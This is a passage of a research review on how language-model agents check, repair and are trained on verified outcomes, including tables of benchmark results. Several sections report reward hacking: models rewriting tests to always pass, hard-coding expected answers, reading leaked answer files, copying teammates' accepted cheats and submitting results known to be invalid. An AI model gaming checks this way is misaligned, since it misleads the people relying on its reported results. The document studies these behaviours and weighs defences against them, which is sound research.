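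For questions with short answers, a harness can sample several answers and submit the most common one without using a verifier. This works as long as the most common answer is correct. On MATH, the accuracy of voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, rose to 98%.

In an extreme example from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro answered one competition problem 200 times. The correct answer, 601, appeared once, and one wrong answer appeared 124 times, so a majority vote would have selected that wrong answer. When the model checked the candidates by comparing them with other responses, it scored the correct solution 0.98 and the next best answer 0.76. Comparing answers helps because a disagreement shows where an error might be, and models judge a step better when they are directed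 to it. This one example doesn't establish how often the method works.

Adding more graders has mixed results, because graders share mistakes. Iyengar analyzed eight model graders' verdicts on answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight graders. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts raised the share of correct answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly moved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

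Mixing two models as solvers also helps less than expected, for a similar reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems. Combining them added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added 5 if their failures were independent.

So the best way to spend a fixed budget depends on the tasks, the models and the verifier. Iyengar's answer is to label a small sample first and estimate these quantities from it. The method came within a point of the best possible split in every setting, while each simple rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. "Always use the strongest model", for instance, lost about 12 points on MATH, where a small budget couldn't pay for even one attempt by the large model but could pay for several by a small one. (The verifier in the MATH test was simulated, and most of the models are from 2024 or earlier.)

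### When a model picks among its own answers

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to spend computing, recommends measuring three things separately: how often a correct answer is present, how often the system picks a correct answer when one is present, and how often the returned answer is correct. Jain's experiment with competition problems, described earlier, shows why. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight answers on 54.7% of the problems and picked a correct one on 41.9%, so it chose correctly on about 77% of the problems where a correct answer was present.

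Many of those problems were probably easy ones on which most of the eight answers were correct, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Jain also compares it with picking at random. GPT-5.4-mini's choices achieved 36% of the improvement over random picking that perfect selection would have, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's achieved 43%. If the baseline is the accuracy of a single attempt, GPT-5.4-mini's baseline must have been about 35%, and choosing among eight answers added about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for perfect selection. Voting didn't solve the selection problem either.

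Jain argues that the gap widens as models improve, because the better of the two solvers had the larger gap. Two models are too few to show a trend. The basic finding is more reliable, because the answers are whole numbers and grading them involves no judgement.

One reason for the gap is that the errors that lead a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and compared how readily each accepted its own wrong answers and those of the other models. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 61% and 85% of its own.

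Results in frontier mathematics are less uniform. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own and one another's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble spotting errors in Gemini's solutions, which is self-approval in Gemini's case but not in GPT-5's. All three most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Detection seems to depend on how subtle an error is as well as on who made it.

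### How a repair loop works

Unlike selection, which discards failed attempts, repair uses them in a cycle of attempt, check, diagnosis, revision and recheck. Luo and colleagues show one such cycle in full. The task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

1. **Attempt.** The agent, running GLM-5.2, replaced the two gaps in the file with proof steps.
2. **Check.** It ran the Coq compiler, which reported an error on line 13 and showed two expressions that it could not match.
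3. **Diagnosis.** The agent concluded that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction.
4. **Revision.** It rewrote that part of the proof.
5. **Recheck.** The file compiled, and the agent stopped.

The official evaluator, which the agent never saw, failed the first version and passed the second. The compiler's message was valuable because it located the fault, which a bare "fail" would not have done. However, the agent had rewritten the whole file, including the theorem statement. Compiling alone would not have caught a change to that statement, so even this check depended partly on the agent.

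Repair can also do damage, since an agent may "fix" a correct answer. Luo and colleagues write the result as a sum:

final accuracy = initial accuracy + wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong

*one axis no brake*, which studies models that revise their answers in debate, points out that the last term is hard to shrink. Revising a correct answer can only do harm, so blocking harmful revisions requires knowing which answers were correct to begin with. The models' internal and external signs of correctness were informative but imperfect. Given one right and one wrong answer, they ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model family.

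### Self-correction in 2023

Three methods from 2023 made repair loops popular, and they differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises and rewrites its own output for up to four rounds, with no outside evidence. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. GPT-4's dialogue replies won 75% of comparisons, up from 25%, but its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty in mathematics was in the check, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When the model was given outside information about which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

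In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for its own program, ran them, wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and tried again. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The quality of the self-written tests explains much of the difference. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. A false pass is particularly harmful in this kind of loop because it stops the model from trying again.

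Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. The model solved 60% unaided and 68% with both tests and notes. With tests but no notes it stayed at 60%. With notes but no tests it fell to 52%, because it had no test results to signal when to stop and edited programs that were already correct. The gain and the drop are each only four problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

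Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, let the model check its answers with a search engine or by running code. They also ran the same loop without the tools, so their study is the most useful of the three for separating the effect of the evidence from that of the extra rounds. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's score rose by an average of 7.7 points with search and 2.3 points without, so about 70% of the gain depended on the search results. The tool mattered less on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, where the gain was 5.7 points with code execution and 4.5 without.

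Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then argued that much of the reported success had come from somewhere other than self-correction. They identified three causes:

- Some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a right answer could never become a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, this raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself, one round of review lowered its score to 38.1%.
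- Some compared many responses with one. Copies of a model debating an answer reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses in total, while a simple vote among nine responses reached 88.2%.
- Some put instructions in the feedback that the first prompt had lacked. In a task from *Self-Refine*, the model had to write a sentence using a long list of given concepts. With a clear first instruction it covered 81.8% of them, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

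When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, every model they tested on these reasoning tasks scored lower after review than before. Even GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of review.

### What has changed since

Later experiments have qualified that conclusion. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors partway through models' reasoning and let them continue. Many models noticed the errors and recovered within the same response, including some without special training for long reasoning. This task differs from reviewing a finished answer on request, where the request may lead the model to suspect an error.

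*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models tended to correct the error in the user's message but leave it uncorrected in their own answer, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix these errors but did not use it on their own text. Training can help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them.

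In 2023, models mostly checked their answers by rereading their reasoning. The largest change since then is that agents now routinely work in environments where they can gather evidence by compiling the file, querying the server or running the program. Luo and colleagues measured how much that helps.

### Ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1

TerminalBench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Luo and colleagues ran ten models on every task three times with the same simple harness, which included no instruction to test their work. Three model graders then read each record and noted the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, whether it went on to check that solution, and what the first round of checking showed. To learn whether the solution was correct, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the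 official evaluator. This worked for 98% of the roughly 2,550 cases they tried.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions that were correct | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
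| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.43% | 49.36% | 51.52% | 57.3% |

*Results from Luo and colleagues for four of the ten models, with the overall average. "Passed" means that the agent's own check found no error.*

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, and every model improved by at least 14.6 points. But when an agent's check found nothing wrong with its first solution, that solution was correct only about half the time.

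These two facts can both be true because a check that misses many errors can still be useful for the ones it finds. When the agents' checks reported an error, they were right 92.65% of the time, so acting on the report was nearly always right. A pass was much weaker evidence, because two thirds of the first solutions were wrong and the agents passed almost 40% of the wrong solutions as well as 90% of the correct ones. These values are very close to those in the example at the start of this section, where pass reliability was 49%.

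The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B missed 30%. GPT-5.5's passes were still far more reliable because it produced fewer wrong solutions. This matches Iyengar's result for fixed tests, where better models' mistakes were also harder to catch.

The stronger models were also much better at repair. Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. A more capable model is likely to do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that better repair would by itself produce better agents.

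Going by the rates for each model, about 19 of the 25 points came from errors that the first round of checking caught and the agent then repaired. The rest presumably came largely from later checks that found errors the first round had missed.

It is harder to say how much of the 25 points the checking caused. The agents spent more time and took more actions after the first solution, and no comparison group spent the same effort on fresh attempts. An agent that expects to keep working may also treat its first complete solution as a draft, so the starting figure could be lower than if it had to submit at once. Still, the agents repaired 49% of detected errors, all on tasks they had just got wrong, while only 32% of their first solutions were correct. Blind retries would probably have fixed fewer of these errors, although many repairs took several rounds.

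The labels contain some error too. On 20 records that people had checked, the three graders were fully right between 77% and 87% of the time. A majority vote should improve on that, but the table reports its figures to more decimal places than the method supports.

When an agent says "I tested it and it works," that is weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the agent tests everything. The testing may have improved the work a great deal. But to find out whether the final version is correct, someone deciding whether to accept it needs a check that the agent doesn't control.

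### Teaching agents to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the weaker models' checking. The usual approach is to train the weaker model, the student, to imitate how a strong model, the teacher, completes whole tasks. The training examples then show how the teacher checks its own solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's.

In their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (described earlier), the teacher takes over once the student has a complete solution. The researchers instructed the teacher, GLM-5.2, to check and repair that solution. They then deleted the instruction and trained the student to reproduce only the teacher's part. For comparison, they trained the same students on the teacher's whole runs on the same tasks, about 7,500 per student.

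| Student | Benchmark | Before training | After imitating whole runs | After imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
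| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

*Average share of tasks solved over three runs, from Luo and colleagues.*

The training used only terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified measures its effect on skills it did not cover. Imitating whole runs badly damaged those skills in the smallest model, while imitating only the checks and repairs mostly preserved or improved them.

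The gains on TerminalBench did not all come from better checking. On average, first solutions improved by 5.5 points, even though the students had never trained on the teacher's first solutions, and the gain after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may affect earlier decisions. The students may also have picked up some of the teacher's general skill at terminal work from its repairs.

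A further experiment tested whether it matters that the student makes the mistakes itself. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on four sets of runs that differed only in which model wrote the first part. It scored 33.3% when it had written that part itself and 29.2% when the teacher had. Its scores fell in between when two other Qwen models had written it. This order matches the method's prediction, but scores varied by 1.4 to 5 points between runs of the same version, so the difference could easily be noise.

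The trained students' gains are unlikely to come from extra attempts. On tasks that every version could solve, the students took 12% to 36% fewer turns than before. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, but with fewer turns they reread their history less often, and the total text they processed fell by 0.3% to 22%.

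## Training agents on checked outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained their student models on runs that had passed an official evaluator, so the evaluator's verdicts changed the models' weights. The two main ways to train on such verdicts are to have a model imitate attempts that passed, or to treat the verdict as a score and make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

### Imitating attempts that passed

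The first route, fine-tuning on passing attempts, works as follows.

1. The model, or a stronger one, makes several attempts at each training task.
2. The verifier checks the attempts, and the developer discards those that fail.
3. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts that are left.
4. The new model makes fresh attempts, and the cycle can start again.

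Liu and colleagues cite two early methods of this kind, STaR and ReST, which trained models on their own filtered output. A later variant, V-STaR, also used the failed attempts to train a verifier.

The share of correct examples in the training set equals the verifier's pass reliability. With the test suite from the earlier example (p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.1), 21% of the examples would be wrong, and the model would imitate them as closely as the correct ones.

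Much smaller shares can matter too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to number puzzles, which ask for a formula that combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the solution file and the test file. They kept only the 15,599 attempts that passed. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed without solving the puzzle, for example by making the test always return "true". Those examples had a large effect later in training, as described below.

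### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the second route, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, made this approach popular, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on verifier errors in such training. It used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

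advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent writes eight patches for a bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing patch gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failing patch gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the agent more likely to write the two passing patches and less likely to write the other six. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal.

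| Patches that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The formula doesn't depend on whether a patch is correct. If one of the two passing patches is wrong, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct one. If a third patch is wrong but passes, it gets +1.29, and the correct patch's advantage also drops to +1.29.

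False passes get the largest rewards on tasks that the agent can't yet do. If all eight patches are wrong and one passes the check, that patch gets +2.65, more than a correct patch gets when two of the eight pass.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If the verifier errs at random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to t − f, where t is the share of correct outputs it accepts and f is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.4 gives half the signal of a perfect one. If t = f, the model learns nothing, and if f is larger than t, training pushes the model toward incorrect outputs.

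Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. False passes also seem to do more damage than false rejections. In a coding experiment with t − f = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With a perfect verifier, it was 20.8.

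Verifier errors that the model can trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. In another study, a model grader tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

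A verifier's f on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use in training. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand can affect most answers once training has rewarded the model for exploiting it.

### How much of the gain comes from the check

Scores often rise a great deal in this kind of training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the rise depends on correct verdicts by training the same models on the same problems and changing only the reward. Its random rewards served as a placebo control, which most studies of checks lack.

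| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

*Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% before training.*

Here correct rewards raised the score about 8 points more than coin-flip rewards did, which was roughly a quarter of the total gain. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from the spurious rewards, and some got worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was written after the model's training cutoff. The other rewards changed the model's score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

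In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that coin flips can teach a model because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. They show that clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise no higher than 1.2% and fall no lower than 0.8%. A word with a probability of 90% can't fall below 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random pushes up and down therefore tend to make likely words even more likely.

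Qwen2.5-Math had one useful habit of this kind, which was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. This increase can't fully explain the higher score, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

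Other researchers have suggested further explanations:

- The model may have seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised benchmark problems and finds little gain on another set, LiveMathBench. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement.
- The starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines in several papers of this kind, including this one. A follow-up post by the team behind the experiment, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone gave a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over the default prompt, with no training.
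- Models may learn to present answers in a form that the grading software can read. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines this for gains outside the subject of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

Memorisation isn't a conclusive explanation for the gains from spurious rewards either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, and found that random rewards with clipping mainly changed how varied the model's outputs were. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two types of logic task.

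A higher benchmark score after training on checked outcomes is thus weak evidence that the check was accurate. Correct verdicts mattered most on new problems and in models that had no useful habit for the training to amplify. Results in those cases are probably a better guide to what models learn from the training.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

If random rewards can bring out habits a model already has, perhaps correct rewards mostly do the same. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing coverage before and after training.

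Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average share solved rises from 5% to 40%. With 100 attempts at each, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families. The base models already had all the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the trained models solved a narrower range of problems.

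This test is imperfect because a model with enough attempts may hit a short numerical answer by luck. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also provides evidence on the other side. A Qwen model trained with correct rewards on fresh problems surpassed its untrained version's best result from 16 attempts, though a Llama model did not. Sixteen attempts are few, and the untrained Qwen might have caught up with more.

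*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether reasoning improves along with accuracy when the reward depends only on the final answer. It does not always improve, but on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The typical answer therefore improved, though the untrained model may have been capable of equally good reasoning on rare occasions.

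For the small open models in these experiments, much of the gain comes from using existing abilities more often, though there is some evidence of gains beyond that. Shao and colleagues limit their version of this claim to the amounts of computing used in open-source training, and much longer training could have different effects.

Whether training creates a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters less to somebody who will run an agent once per task. A model that can fix a bug in one attempt out of twenty is of little use without a good verifier to find the successful attempt. If training raises the success rate to four in five, the agent is far more useful.

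### Code models that review their own training data

In the first route, the model can also be its own verifier. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared self-review with external checks in four small code models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. One external filter required programs to compile, and another limited their length and repetition. For self-review, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter it scored highest.

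| Model | Before training | No review | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

*Scores (%) on HumanEval+ / MBPP+, extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, before training and after five rounds. For each kind of review, the table shows the filter that did best on HumanEval+.*

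Every model got much worse under every filter. In the clearest case of self-review, the model's scores for its own programs went up while the programs became less correct. Song and colleagues prove that once a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, its review has no effect on training. In the terms used here, t then equals f, so the pass reliability is p, the share of programs that would have been correct without a filter.

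The paper's results don't establish its conclusion that stable training of this kind needs external verification. Self-review ended with higher HumanEval+ scores than the external filter for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no review at all. The external filters were weak, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of selected programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but the model's scores still collapsed. The experiment shows that an external check is not enough if it measures the wrong thing. It leaves open how well a good external check would have worked, because none of the filters tested whether the programs did what they were supposed to do.

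### How often models cheat

Reward hacking can mean changing the test, writing code that recognises the test's inputs, or finding an answer that was left accessible to the agent. Measured rates vary greatly, partly because some tests offer more opportunities for reward hacking than others.

Khalifa and colleagues used their number puzzles to study how cheating develops. They trained eight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding any solution that passed the editable test, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on the 15,599 passing attempts by o4-mini, 1.2% of which showed cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B now cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak of training and in over 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated. The few examples of cheating were enough to start the behaviour in some models,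 and the rewards then reinforced it.

The cheating also appeared in tasks outside the training. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's apparently successful programs that cheated rose from 4% to 41%, according to a model grader whose labels agreed moderately to substantially with people's. Most of the cheating programs hard-coded the expected answers, a different trick from the one in the training examples.

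*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often finished models cheated on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly but also had shortcuts, such as a file with the answers in a neighbouring folder. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

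DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in only 0.6% of runs. Thaman takes this as strong evidence linking reinforcement learning with cheating, but notes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Two of them had never cheated on the standard versions, and their increases, to 1.8% and 1.2%, are small enough to be chance. The pattern fits the table of advantages above, where a lone pass on a hard task has the largest advantage.

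Newer agents do not necessarily do better when a planted shortcut is more obvious. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put such shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, and its graders judged that seven frontier agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in teams can also learn from one another's work without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

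When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before they had seen their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. After the first round, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

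Later experiments changed one thing at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. (Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.)

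Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents apparently took acceptance as permission to cheat and learned the method from the code, so a rejection label removed the permission but left the method in the record.

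Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the check had accepted a cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule lowered cheating from 64% to 21%. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning.

The effect also reached beyond immediate teammates and, to some extent, beyond the task. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

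These rates come from tasks that nobody could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't measure how often real teams of agents cheat. There is much stronger evidence that a verdict on one agent's work changes what others do, because many of the comparisons changed only a label. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered training data, but Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that they could.

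### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Effect on cheating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated grader, fewer visible files, random file names and checks of each step (Thaman) | 6.5% → 0.8% of runs | No clear loss: task success 83.2% → 82.8% |
| Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data (Khalifa and colleagues) | Stayed near zero | A correct check of every example, once |
| Lower reward for detected cheating (Khalifa and colleagues) | Fell below 20% | A detector that runs throughout training |
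| Instructions not to change the tests, added during training (Khalifa and colleagues) | Fell below 20% | Real success fell to about 40%, or to zero with stricter wording |
| Prompts that stress valid results (*BAITBENCH*) | Fell by 6.2 points | Not known |

The most effective defences made cheating harder or removed examples of it. In Thaman's tests, isolating the grader was the best single measure, lowering the cheating rate from 6.5% to 3.8%, but the four measures together lowered it far more. These measures blocked shortcuts Thaman knew about, and future models may find others. Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some cases, because in 28% of the cheating runs with visible reasoning, the model did not explicitly justify the cheating.

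Khalifa and colleagues also got the best real performance by cleaning the data, with about 78% of puzzles solved. Cleaning was easy because a short program can check whether a puzzle has been solved. In most software tasks, finding the false passes would require a better verifier than the one that passed them. Lowering the reward for cheating is less demanding, since in this setting it only requires detecting that a file has changed.

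Held-out tests, which are hidden from the model, can reveal whether a rising reward reflects real progress. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. However, stricter tests can reject correct work. When language models wrote extra tests to close gaps in a coding benchmark, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this.

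A better model grader can also help, but it takes more computing. In another study from the review, training with a small grader of 4 billion parameters stalled at a reward of 0.70, while a grader of 30 billion reached 0.87. Using a grader to punish cheating is harder, because the model being trained can learn to get past it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties from a model grader or a probe of the model's internal activity gave limited protection and hurt performance, but adding easier training problems reduced cheating.

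Human examples may help keep the benefits of an imperfect check while limiting cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined rewards from the editable puzzle test with learning from demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. The resulting model solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on perfect verdicts and rarely cheated. Training on the demonstrations alone also produced little cheating but hardly improved accuracy, so the flawed check was still useful.

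## Deciding which changes a self-improving agent keeps

An agent can also improve without changing its model's weights. It edits the software and text around the model, such as its code, written rules or skill library, and uses the new version on later tasks. Many of these edits make the agent worse, so the system needs a way to decide which to keep.

### The loop

Liu and colleagues describe four steps: a mechanism proposes a change, evaluates it, selects it and applies it. For a coding agent that can only edit a file by rewriting the whole file, one round might go like this:

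1. The agent reads the logs of tasks it failed and proposes a tool that replaces a single passage.
2. It writes the tool into its own code, and the harness runs the new version on some test tasks.
3. An acceptance gate compares the results with those of the current version.
4. If the new version passes the gate, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the harness restores the saved copy, a step called a rollback.

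The next proposal comes from whichever version survived, so a bad decision at the gate affects every later round.

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove that in practice for an agent built on a language model. For example, giving the agent a new testing tool may help in one setup and confuse it in another. Practical systems test each change instead, and what they keep depends on how good the test is.

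### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The agent started with a command line, a simple file editor and a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an existing version of the agent. That version read its own test logs, then chose and added a feature. The new version then attempted 10 benchmark tasks, and up to 200 if it did well.

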